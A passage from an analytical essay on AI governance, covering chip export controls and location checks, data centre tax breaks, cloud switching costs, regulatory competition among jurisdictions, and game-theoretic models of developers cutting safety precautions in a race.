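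The rule's legal basis is as uncertain as it was for Fable 5. BIS used to advise that its rules did not cover renting out computing capacity, and it supported a bill in Congress, still not law, that would extend them to remote access. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) therefore questions whether BIS has the authority for everything in the rule. The rule has a clear security purpose, because a military model can be trained just as well on rented chips as on owned ones. But it also gives Washington more power over data centre owners in allied countries, who may have no dealings with any army.

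Members of Congress have also proposed making the chips report where they are. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require exported advanced chips to include some means of verifying their location. One method uses the speed of light. A server at a known place sends the chip a coded question that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond and has to go there and back, so after a delay of *T* milliseconds the chip can be at most

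d = 100 × T kilometres

away. A reply after 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is within 1,000 kilometres. A smuggler can make the chip look further away by slowing the answer, but he can't make it look nearer unless he extracts its secret key. In December 2025 Nvidia confirmed that it had built optional location software of its own.

Such checks would mostly catch secret moves. They would make little difference to a developer that moved openly, because a government that was looking would notice the freight and electricity demand of a hundred thousand chips anyway. Checking a chip's location also doesn't switch it off, though people outside the United States may reasonably wonder whether a government that can require location checks will later ask for the ability to switch chips off.

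### Tax breaks for buildings that can't leave

Once a data centre stands in Ohio it will stay there, so the competition for it takes place beforehand. Many American states exempt data centres from sales tax on the equipment they buy. That seemed cheap when a data centre was a shed full of ordinary servers. TechRadar's *They seem to have more money than God* compares what some states expected to give up with what they did:

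| State | Forecast cost | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio | $136 million (for 2026) | $1.6 billion |
| Virginia | $57 million (forecast in 2021) | Almost $2 billion |
| Georgia | Just under $500 million (for 2025) | Almost $2 billion |
| Texas | | Just over $1 billion |

Ohio's exemption cost nearly twelve times the forecast, and just over 5% of the state's tax revenue. Governor Mike DeWine then paused new applications.

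The reported cost overstates Ohio's loss if some of the centres came only because of the exemption, since Ohio could not have taxed equipment that went to Indiana. The economist Timothy Bartik estimated in 2018 that typical incentives change where between 2% and 25% of the firms that receive them locate. If that held for data centres, Ohio would have collected between $1.2 billion and almost $1.6 billion without the exemption. Data centres may be more sensitive to incentives than the average firm because equipment is a large part of their costs, but they also have to go where they can get power and land.

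Raymond Vernon's *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971) describes how oil and copper companies in poor countries tended to lose bargaining power after construction. Before a mine exists, the government needs the company's money and skill, so it offers low taxes. Once the company has sunk its capital into the mine and the mine proves profitable, the government needs the company less and asks for more. Vernon called the original agreement an obsolescing bargain.

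Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion, with $3 billion going to the building and its power connection and $7 billion to chips. Leaving interest aside, it will earn $12 billion above its running costs before the chips wear out. The company won't build it if the state plans to take more than $2 billion, or 17% of those earnings. Once the centre is running, the company could close it and sell the chips for perhaps $4 billion, so the state could take up to $8 billion, or 67%, and the company would still stay.

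A copper mine may produce for decades, but AI chips are out of date within several years. When a data centre's chips need replacing, its owner must choose again whether to spend $7 billion in this state or another, and the most the state can take falls from 67% to 42%, or $5 billion. That is still well above the original 17% because the building and the power connection are already there. Unlike Vernon's mining companies, the owner therefore regains some bargaining power with each generation of chips.

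Ohio's pause doesn't fit Vernon's prediction very well. He would have expected the state to raise taxes on the centres it already had. Instead it withdrew an offer to companies that had not yet built anything and could still go to another state. A simpler explanation is that Ohio had found out what the exemption cost. Tristan Rader, a Democratic Ohio legislator, has made a proposal closer to Vernon's prediction, which is to renegotiate the exemptions the state has given to companies such as Amazon, Meta and Google.

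Texas also called a pause in 2026. Its law lets a qualifying centre keep the exemption for at least ten years, so stopping new approvals would again not affect the captive centres. Both states want more data centres, and breaking their promises to existing ones would make new ones harder to attract. The bargain with Amazon or Google is also less one-sided than the one with the owner of a single mine, because each company is probably planning its next site while it argues about the last.

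State governments have more control over the power supply. A data centre can't run for long without the grid unless it has its own generators, which usually need permits too. A 2025 Texas law requires large new users to let the grid operator disconnect them in an emergency. Power companies also take a risk when they build lines and substations for a customer who may close down early and leave households to pay for them. In July 2025 Ohio's regulator ordered new large data centres in the area of one utility, AEP Ohio, to pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, for up to twelve years, even if they don't use it. The order made leaving more expensive, but its purpose was to protect households from the bill.

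### Tenants and their landlords

The company that owns a data centre is often not the one that trains models there. Google and Meta train models in data centres they own. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic have relied almost entirely on the large cloud companies, although both are reportedly interested in owning capacity and Anthropic planned to buy a large number of Google's TPUs in 2026.

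If Ohio raises its taxes, a data center tenant can move its work to Virginia when the lease ends. The owner has to stay, like the landlord in Epple and Zelenitz's model. But because demand now exceeds capacity, the owner might pass much of the tax on to the tenant.

A developer that rents compute will find it harder to leave its cloud provider than to leave a jurisdiction. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority concluded in July 2025 that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30 to 40% of the British cloud market and that fewer than 1% of customers switched provider in a year. One reason it gave was the fees that providers charge for moving data out. At Amazon's list price of roughly 5 to 9 cents per gigabyte, a developer would pay less than $100 to move a terabyte of model weights, but something like $500,000 to move ten petabytes of training data. That would be a serious expense for a start-up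 but a minor one for a frontier developer.

The European Union's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, is meant to make it easier for all cloud customers in the EU to switch providers. A customer can give two months' notice, and the provider then normally has 30 days to complete the move. Providers can charge no more than the move costs them, and from 12 January 2027 they can't charge for it at all. The three largest providers began waiving these fees in early 2024 for customers who leave altogether. A developer may still have to pay a penalty for ending a fixed-term contract early, rewrite software tuned for one kind of chip, and find another provider with spare chips.

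Contracts matter most for frontier developers. In October 2025, OpenAI committed to buying $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. A commitment that large makes it hard for OpenAI to leave, but it also makes Microsoft dependent on OpenAI, since Microsoft would struggle to find another customer for so much capacity at once. A small developer paying by the hour can leave at any time, with little effect on its provider.

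A compute provider can also harm a developer without changing their contract. Amazon's report set off the Fable 5 order, and Anthropic could not have deterred the report by threatening to move to another provider, even if it had known about it in time. The report was a useful check if the flaw was serious, since Amazon had the skill to find it and enough independence to report it. If the flaw was minor, Anthropic lost its best product for two and a half weeks because of a competitor's report. Anthropic has kept working with Amazon, and they are now drafting a common scale with Microsoft and Google for judging how serious such bypasses are.

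### Computing power at home or in the Gulf

Governments that disliked their position in June 2026 have been trying to build their own computing capacity. The European Commission announced €20 billion in 2025 for "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Mistral has been installing 18,000 Nvidia chips south of Paris. In Abu Dhabi, the Emirati company G42 is building a campus for OpenAI and others that is meant to reach five gigawatts, about five times the power of the largest AI data centre operating in September 2026. The Gulf states offer cheap energy and plenty of capital, which might attract a developer that found American grids full or American rules too strict.

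The chips in all of these projects come mainly from Nvidia. The Emirates and Saudi Arabia need American licences to buy them, and in November 2025 the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, or the equivalent, for a company in each country. A developer who moved to Abu Dhabi to escape American control would therefore still need American approval for further shipments. Omran Sharaf, an Emirati assistant foreign minister, told Axios that partners should help to set such controls "rather than having something that gets imposed". European countries such as France can generally buy without a licence now, but the department could change that as quickly as it changed the rules for Fable 5. Buying from Google or AMD instead wouldn't help, since both are also American.

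A national data centre still gives a government more time to respond to a cutoff than a subscription to an American model does. If a French ministry runs a Mistral model on chips already installed in France, a letter from the US government can stop the next delivery of chips but doesn't shut down the service that day. The ministry has until the chips wear out, perhaps several years, to find a replacement, whereas Fable 5's users had a few hours. Its staff might have to accept a weaker model, however. The French government may also gain power over its own citizens, because it runs the model itself and no outside supplier can refuse its requests.

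The German Marshall Fund considers full technological independence unachievable for Europe, but notes that the United States also depends on other countries. Every advanced chip factory needs machines from ASML, a Dutch company, and German, Japanese and South Korean firms supply other parts of the chip supply chain. Carney has proposed that a group of "middle powers" share computing capacity and use such firms as leverage. This could counter an abusive American order if the group stayed united. But each member would be tempted to make its own deal for access to the best models, and the Dutch would risk losing ASML's sales to American customers for the sake of countries that make no such machines.

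## Does competition among jurisdictions remove bad AI rules or weaken good ones?

Frontier developers seldom move, because their chips, staff and power supply are hard to relocate. Lawmakers who propose an AI rule still hear that it will drive companies away. Developers have easier ways to avoid a rule than moving, and governments can respond to most of them.

### A firm's choices and a government's replies

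Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, in *AI regulation* (2025), treat AI rulemaking as a game in which governments and companies take turns. A government first decides whether to regulate a technology that it thinks harms its citizens. If it does, it normally limits the rule to conduct on its own territory, where it has the courts and staff to enforce it. Each company then complies, withdraws from the market or tries to evade the rule through regulatory arbitrage, which means moving an activity to a jurisdiction with laxer rules while still selling to customers in the old one. The government then either tolerates the evasion or extends its law to conduct abroad.

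Google Books shows how easily a digital service can evade a jurisdiction's rules. Google scanned the books in the United States, where it could rely on the doctrine of fair use, and Europeans could then search them online. Only the scanning was likely to break European copyright law, and it took place outside Europe. But governments can close such gaps. After an American appeals court ruled that Microsoft didn't have to hand over e-mails stored in Europe, Congress passed the CLOUD Act of 2018, which lets American investigators with a warrant demand a US company's data wherever it is stored. Lancieri and colleagues think evasion is fairly rare partly because companies expect governments to respond this way.

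When several governments regulate, a company can share its gains from evading rules with the country it moves to. Ireland attracted technology companies with low taxes and light regulation. The companies brought well-paid jobs, which gave Ireland a reason to keep pleasing them, while the harms fell on other EU countries. Lancieri and colleagues call this a form of regulatory capture, in which regulators come to serve the companies they regulate. A company can also capture a regulator without moving. In a later summary, Lancieri and colleagues give a partial example, the Paris developer Mistral, which lobbied in late 2023, with the French government's support, against strict duties for models like its own.

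Lancieri and colleagues describe four possible global outcomes, depending on how strongly governments disagree and how much companies lose by making several versions of a product. Countries may keep different rules side by side, as they do for consumer warranties, or agree on common ones, as competition authorities partly have for mergers. One large market's rules may spread because companies adopt them everywhere. Or the rules may become so different that companies have to build separate products or abandon some markets. For AI, the researchers expect mostly fragmentation, with occasional cooperation between allies, because governments see the technology as a matter of national security. They also warn that companies may play governments off against each other until the rules are weak everywhere.

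### How a strict market exports its rules

A company that wants to sell in a strict market may find it cheaper to follow that market's rules everywhere than to make two products. The political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect in *Trading Up* (1995). California set tougher limits on car exhaust than other American states. Car makers would not give up so large a market, and other states later tightened their limits to match.

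Saikawa (2013), in *Policy Diffusion of Emission Standards*, followed 129 countries over twenty years and found a similar race to the top, which she attributes to pressure from countries that import cars. *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders* also found that developing countries that exported more cars to strict markets tended to have stricter emission limits at home.

But the effect doesn't extend to every kind of rule. Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a ‘California effect’ in US environmental policymaking*, studied the cost of all kinds of pollution control in American states from 1977 to 1994 and found that California had at best a minor influence on other states. A likely reason is that California's limits apply to every car sold there, wherever it was built, so a carmaker can't escape them by moving its factory. California's limits on paper mills don't apply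 to a mill in Georgia, so a paper company can escape them by moving.

Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, argued that the European Union exports its rules in this way without needing other countries' agreement. In a 2021 interview, *The European Union in a globalised world*, Bradford listed five conditions for this effect. The jurisdiction needs a large consumer market, regulators able to enforce its rules, and the political will to make them strict. The rules must target something that can't move away, such as consumers, rather than capital. Companies must also find it impractical or too expensive to treat each market differently. She distinguished a de facto effect, where companies follow EU rules worldwide, from a de jure effect, where other governments copy them into law.

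A small calculation shows why the last condition matters so much. Suppose a developer earns m in the strict market. Following the rule there costs c, keeping a separate version for that market costs d, and following the rule in the rest of the world as well costs g. The developer stays in the market if

m > c + min(d, g),

where min(d, g) is the smaller of the two. If it stays, it sells one version everywhere when g is less than d.

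Let m be 10 and c be 3. If the rule requires developers to publish their safety tests, g is close to zero because anyone in the world can read a published report, so the rule is exported. If the rule bars developers from training on users' posts, g might be 6, because following it everywhere means giving up all other users' posts too, while a separate version might cost only 1. The developer makes a European version and changes nothing elsewhere. If the developer can't tell what the law requires and sets aside another 7 for possible fines, c rises to 10 and it withdraws.

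Most AI features are easier to vary by country than a car is, since a developer can switch one off in a single country. Training is harder to vary, because few developers would pay to train a frontier model twice. A rule about training could therefore spread further than a rule about features, if it applies to training abroad. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. But Lancieri and colleagues point out that copyright law may not cover training outside the EU, which gives developers a reason to train elsewhere, much as Google did with its scanners.

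### What the AI Act has exported so far

Most large developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Signatories to the safety chapter have to write down how they assess and reduce severe risks. A developer will normally write one document for the whole world, so people outside Europe may benefit from it. But several developers had published similar documents before the EU's AI Act applied, so any benefit isn't due entirely to the EU.

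The EU has had less chance to export its rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring and lending. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Siegmann and Anderljung thought a de facto effect especially likely among large American companies selling these systems. Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, also from 2022, expected the rules to matter abroad for systems built into international platforms, but much less for software made for local customers. Neither forecast has been properly tested, because the EU postponed the high-risk duties before they applied.

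Other governments have copied parts of the Act. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, has a category of "high-impact" AI that resembles the Act's "high-risk" category, though its fines are tiny by comparison. Colorado's 2024 law also used the term "high-risk", but the state replaced that law in 2026.

Exported rules can be an abuse of power, or at least a use of it that the people affected in other countries can't vote against. ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026) objects that the EU imposes rules on countries whose people had no part in making them and whose conditions may differ. ITIF is a Washington think tank that receives money from technology companies, but it is right that a software firm in Nairobi must follow rules it had no say in if it wants European customers.

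### Threats to leave, and what followed

In May 2023 Sam Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI would try to comply with the AI Act, but would stop operating in the EU if it couldn't. Two days later he wrote that the company had no plans to leave. The Act, adopted in 2024, included duties for general-purpose models but didn't classify them all as high-risk, which OpenAI had feared it would. OpenAI stayed and signed the code of practice. Altman's warning may have added to the pressure for a lighter law, but European lawmakers were already arguing over how to treat such models, and no one can isolate its effect.

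OpenAI had withdrawn ChatGPT from Italy on 31 March that year, after the data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. The law stayed the same, and OpenAI changed its conduct instead, restoring the service four weeks later with clearer privacy information, an age check and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training.

Other companies withheld products without threatening to leave. Meta announced in July 2024 that it would withhold its next image-and-text models from the EU, blaming an "unpredictable" regulatory environment. Apple had said in June that it would hold back its new AI features there. Lancieri and colleagues mention both as companies pushing back against the AI Act, but other laws were the main cause. Meta was arguing with the Irish privacy regulator over training on Europeans' posts, and Apple objected to the Digital Markets Act, which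 requires it to open its devices to competitors' products. Apple released the features in the EU on 31 March 2025, five months after releasing them in the United States, though the Digital Markets Act hadn't changed. Meta started training on Europeans' public posts in May 2025, after giving users more notice and an easier way to object. It continued to exclude European developers from some of its models.

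Delays like these harm users. FII Institute (2026) cites a survey of more than 1,000 technology firms in which nearly 60% of EU and UK developers reported delayed launches and a third had removed features to comply with rules. These figures are weak evidence of the AI Act's effects, since most of its duties had not yet applied and the UK isn't in the EU.

In California, Senator Scott Wiener's bill SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to test them for severe dangers and be able to shut them down. The start-up investor Y Combinator organised a letter against it, which more than 140 companies signed. According to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*, the signatories claimed that firms outside California would escape the rules, so developers might leave. Wiener answered that the bill applied to anyone doing business in the state,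 wherever they were based. If he was right, a developer would have had to give up its Californian customers as well as its offices there to escape the bill. OpenAI also warned that engineers and entrepreneurs would go elsewhere.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. Lancieri and colleagues attribute the veto to pressure from technology companies, which invoked the race to innovate. Newsom objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, with too little regard for how people use them, though he also stressed how many leading AI companies California has. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower bill by Wiener, which requires large frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents but omits the shutdown requirement. The warnings may have deprived the public of some protection, but they did not keep California from regulating.

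The one reported plan to leave California concerned a different kind of oversight, that of charities. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's executives had discussed leaving the state if its attorney general, Rob Bonta, blocked the conversion of their non-profit's business into a more ordinary company. OpenAI denied planning to move. In October Bonta allowed the conversion, with conditions on safety and on the charity's control, and announced that OpenAI had also promised to stay in California. He may have given up stricter conditions to get this promise. But he had legal power over the charity's assets, and OpenAI could not easily have escaped that power by moving.

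No frontier developer in these cases moved its headquarters because of an AI rule. The companies that withheld products gave better evidence of what a rule cost them than those that only warned they might leave, because they gave up some business to avoid the rule.

### Europe's delay

The EU's duties for high-risk AI used in areas such as hiring, lending and education were due to take effect in August 2026. The AI Omnibus, a law in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the duties for AI built into regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices, from August 2027 to August 2028.

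The Commission gave competitiveness as one reason. Lancieri and colleagues trace this concern to a 2024 expert report for the Commission's president, which criticised the Act as too complex given Europe's position in global AI competition. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. They compared Europe with places where companies seemed to be growing faster, as voters do in yardstick competition. Their companies were well established in Europe, so they weren't relying mainly on a threat to leave. Such a comparison shows new companies and product launches but leaves out the people a hiring program has wrongly rejected.

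The delay also had a practical reason. The Act leaves much of the detail to technical standards, and the bodies writing them were late. A company that makes hiring software could reasonably object to complying with a standard that didn't exist yet. But this better explains a delay until the standards are ready than a delay to fixed dates, which may be too early or too late.

Competitive pressure did not weaken every rule. The Omnibus kept the duties for general-purpose models and added a ban, which applies from December 2026, on AI systems for making sexual images of people without their consent. Users of xAI's Grok had made thousands of such images at the start of the year. The harm was easy to see and the victims could complain in public, whereas a rejected job applicant may never know that software was involved.

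### States that legislated anyway

Connecticut's legislature passed a broad AI bill, SB 5, in May 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the CCIA, a trade group for technology companies, asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto the bill, arguing that it would fragment regulation, but that he signed it. By the CCIA's count, American states introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131.

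New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, also against industry opposition. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's SB 53. The changes cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million and removed a ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The law, which takes effect in January 2027, still requires developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours. A developer can't avoid it by moving to New Jersey if its models are still available in New York.

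Illinois has regulated uses of AI that are tied to people in the state. Since January 2026, employers there may not use AI that discriminates against workers, and must tell workers when they use AI in decisions such as hiring. A 2025 law bans AI systems from providing therapy. Ash, a mental health chatbot, stopped serving people in Illinois and asked them to write to their legislators. The law was meant to cause withdrawals like this, but it may have made some of those people worse off if they turned to a general chatbot with fewer safeguards, as the company warned.

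Colorado weakened its AI law, though more in response to lawsuits than to companies leaving the state. The 2024 law required companies to guard against discrimination by high-risk systems. xAI and the US Justice Department sued, and the state replaced the law in May 2026, before any court had ruled. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the new version mainly requires notices, and the privacy group EPIC says it removes many important safety and testing requirements. Colorado's politicians had also worried about the first law's effect on local technology companies since the day it passed.

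Companies that move to another state to avoid these laws may face AI laws there too. Texas is a popular destination for firms leaving California, but it has an AI law that took effect in 2026. The law forbids developing AI that encourages suicide or crime, and requires government agencies and health care providers to tell people when they are dealing with AI, according to WTOP News' *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026).

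### Should Congress end the competition among states?

Congress can override, or pre-empt, state law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump issued an executive order that set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones.

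In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national AI standard. The Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026) reports that, under the proposal, states could still enforce general laws against fraud and decide where data centres go, but "should not be permitted to regulate AI development". In July the Federal Trade Commission argued in a proposed policy statement that federal rules already override laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the agency has no such authority.

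Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes a June draft by two House members, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, that would have put a three-year freeze on state rules about how companies build AI. In exchange for this pre-emption, large frontier developers would have had to publish safety plans, hire independent auditors every six months and pay up to $1 million a day for each violation. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) still thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

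Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower version, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It would bar states from adding their own requirements for developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. After Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, Trahan proposed replacing the ban with a federal minimum that states could exceed. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). As of early December, no federal statute broadly overrides state AI laws, and Trump could veto one.

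Whether Congress sets a floor or a ceiling determines which kind of competition remains among states. A federal ceiling stops Connecticut from being stricter than the federal government. If it comes with real federal duties, it also stops Texas from attracting developers with laxer rules. The ten-year ban had no such duties, so it would have ended competition by leaving nearly all the states equally lax. A floor prevents states from undercutting each other but lets them try stricter rules. Companies would still face differing requirements above the floor, which is the problem they wanted Congress to solve. The CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, gave an example at a panel covered in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). He said some laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they can use to do it,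 and he warned that smaller businesses might withdraw from some states.

### Room to experiment, or a race to the bottom?

Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, told the same panel that states are "laboratories of democracy", where one state tries a rule and others copy it if it works. New York's use of California's text fits this description only in part. New York signed its version before California's law took effect, so it was copying a political compromise that had not yet been tested.

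People who distrust regulators want competition for another reason. A 2025 article on Human Progress, a website that promotes open markets, objects that a federal AI regulator could decide alone which products to license or ban. The hope is that countries will become "flags of convenience" for AI, like Panama and Liberia, where shipowners register vessels to get lower taxes and lighter rules. The order that took Fable 5 away from its users supports the objection to a federal regulator, because a single department made the decision in days. The article's suggested refuges are less convincing. They include Estonia, which has to apply the AI Act as an EU member, and the Emirates, which need American permission to buy chips.

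Shipping also shows how one jurisdiction's lax rules can harm people in another. In 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, a tanker registered in Liberia, broke up off Brittany and spilled more than 200,000 tonnes of oil. French fishermen and hotel owners suffered most, and they had no say in Liberia's rules. European governments responded in 1982 by agreeing to inspect foreign ships in their own ports. Owners could still register their ships cheaply abroad, but the ships had to meet the ports' standards to trade there. The AI Act applies the same idea to models that companies sell in Europe.

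United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (2026) warns that developers may move to laxer jurisdictions to avoid demanding safety tests, until avoiding the tests becomes a competitive advantage. It names no developer that has done this. It proposes that countries recognise each other's safety certificates, so that a developer that passes a strict test once can sell in many places.

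Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, is more concerned about governments that drop rules to win a race with rivals, mainly the United States and China. He calls this the Regulation Sacrifice and argues that it fails to achieve its own goals. Any lead gained this way will be short, because the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Good rules need not slow companies down, and may help them by reducing uncertainty. An unregulated race also makes cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control over AI more likely, including for the country that is ahead.

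His point about short leads can also support the other side. If capabilities spread within months, strict rules in one country do little to prevent dangerous models from existing, because a rival will soon have them too. But a country could still reduce the dangers from its own companies and from what they sell at home. Abiri's claim that investment flows toward regulated markets is hard to reconcile with the United States, which has light federal rules and by far the most private investment in AI. However, the United States had the money and talent before anyone regulated AI.

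The answer depends largely on whether a country gains by deregulating alone. If it doesn't, as Abiri argues, each government should keep its safeguards whatever the others do, and no treaty is needed. If it does, each country may weaken its rules even though all would be safer if none did, and only an agreement among them would help.

### Who bears the harm when a rule goes?

Competition among jurisdictions will remove some bad rules and weaken some good ones. One way to judge whether a lost rule was a good one is to ask who will suffer the harm it was meant to prevent, and whether those people could have refused that harm or voted against it.

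Suppose a rule prevents harm worth H and costs companies C to follow. The world is better off with the rule if H is greater than C. But a government that counts only harm to its own people sees sH, where s is the share that falls on them. If it expects to lose D when developers leave, it drops the rule whenever

sH < D.

Suppose H is 100, C is 20 and D is 5, and the harm would fall evenly on everyone in the world. The rule is clearly worth having. California has about 0.5% of the world's people, so it would bear a harm of 0.5 and drop the rule. The United States, with about 4%, would also drop it, but only just, and the EU, with 5.5%, would keep it. If all the harm fell on Californians, California would keep the rule too. This is an argument for large jurisdictions making the rules about worldwide dangers, and so for a federal floor. It also suggests that California passed SB 53 because its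 lawmakers cared about people elsewhere or didn't believe that developers would leave.

The table applies the question to some of the rules above, and to an imagined licence that translators' associations might demand for AI translation.

| Rule dropped or weakened | Who bears the harm it was meant to prevent | Could they refuse it or vote against it? |
|---|---|---|
| Licence for AI translation (imagined) | Mostly customers who buy poor translations | Yes, they can choose a human or another service |
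| Colorado's duties for high-risk AI | People in Colorado who apply for jobs or loans | They can vote in Colorado, but the employer or bank chose the software |
| EU high-risk duties, postponed | The same groups in the EU | They can vote, but many won't know that AI was involved |
| SB 1047's testing and shutdown duties | Potentially anyone in the world | Very few, since most live outside California |

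If the translation licence disappeared, that would be fairly good evidence that it was a bad rule, because the people it was meant to protect can look after themselves. Pressure from companies is almost no evidence about the merits of SB 1047. The people who warned that companies would leave were mostly those the bill would have restrained, as with Delaware's company law, and few of the people it might have protected could vote in California.

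Companies can get around this test by denying that a rule prevents any harm, and sometimes they will be right. A duty to file the same safety report with 50 states may protect nobody, in which case it doesn't matter who would have borne the harm. To decide whether a rule prevents harm, lawmakers have to look at what it does. For instance, they can check whether a regulator has ever used the extra reports to find a problem that the first report didn't reveal.

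## Does rivalry among developers weaken their own safeguards?

When a government drops or postpones an AI rule, people have to rely on the safeguards that developers adopt on their own. Those safeguards take time, and a developer that spends three months testing a model for dangerous abilities gives its rivals that time to overtake it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that companies can lose market share because of such delays.

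In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 risks from AI. One was "competitive dynamics", meaning races that lead to the release of unsafe systems. On average, the experts gave it a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nobody takes new precautions, and no more than 10% with practical precautions. These estimates are opinions, but the experts evidently thought that precautions could reduce the risk from racing.

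### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams that each want to build the first powerful AI. It appeared in a journal in 2016, and later models build on it.

Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, regardless of how careful the losers were.

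A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind which team succeeds, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, both know this, and e is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety of 0.7, its score is 0.1. The second team can beat that with a safety just under 0.5, for an expected payoff of almost 0.5. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is only 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. So it cuts its safety, and the leader has to cut its own to stay ahead.

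The cutting stops when the second team would gain nothing by winning. To draw level with the leader it needs a safety of s − d, where d is the gap in capability. That is no better than losing if

s − d ≤ s(1 − e), or s ≤ d/e.

The gap is 0.2, so the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. The second team loses the race, but its presence makes the winner less careful. If e were 1, the chance of disaster would be 80%. If e were 0.2, or the gap were 0.5, the leader could take every precaution and still win.

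The table applies the paper's formulas to teams whose capabilities fall at random between 0 and 1. It gives the chance of disaster:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 50% | 80% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 67% | 83% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% | 67% | 83% |

Greater hostility between teams and a larger number of teams both increase the danger here. But extra teams don't increase it if skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to beat many rivals than to beat one.

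More surprisingly, the race is safest when no team knows its position. Each team then chooses a level of safety suited to the average race. When teams know how close their rivals are, the leader of a close race cuts its safety sharply. The leader of a lopsided race can add safety only up to the maximum, which isn't enough to make up for the cuts in close races.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on this model to study what happens if firms promise to share very large profits from AI. Such a promise would in effect lower e, because a firm that came second would still receive something.

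### Does a shared danger slow the race?

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a disaster hurts every team, so even the most reckless has some reason to be careful. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a shared catastrophe can have no effect on a firm's decision. In a simplified version, let W be the value of winning, L the value of coming second, and D the harm from a catastrophe, which has the same probability p whoever wins. A firm that wins expects (1 − p)W − pD, and a firm that comes second expects (1 − p)L − pD. The difference is (1 − p)(W − L), so the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect the choice.

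This argument assumes that a firm can't reduce the danger by holding back. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, drop that assumption. In their model, two firms can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible only when the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety research. A leader that pauses at that threshold will lose its lead, but the firm that catches up also has a reason not to cross it.

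In Fudenberg and Koh's game, firms race if the risk is low and hold back without any government telling them to if it is high. In between, either outcome can last, depending largely on what each firm expects of the other. Hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival notices. They have the opposite effect in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where teams choose once and can't respond to what they learn later.

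Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is less hopeful about firms left to themselves. Let V be the amount by which one more month of delay reduces the cumulative hazard, a measure of total catastrophe risk. An industry under a common rule would accept the delay if V were at least r, the monthly rate at which it discounts future profits. A lab in a race among N labs accepts it only if

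V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where π is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner as a prize, and κ measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning it. Nr replaces r because each lab counts only its own share of the danger it adds. The second term is the prize it might lose to a rival. With three labs, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the lab demands a reduction of about 8.3% before it will wait a month. Under the common rule, 0.25% would be enough.

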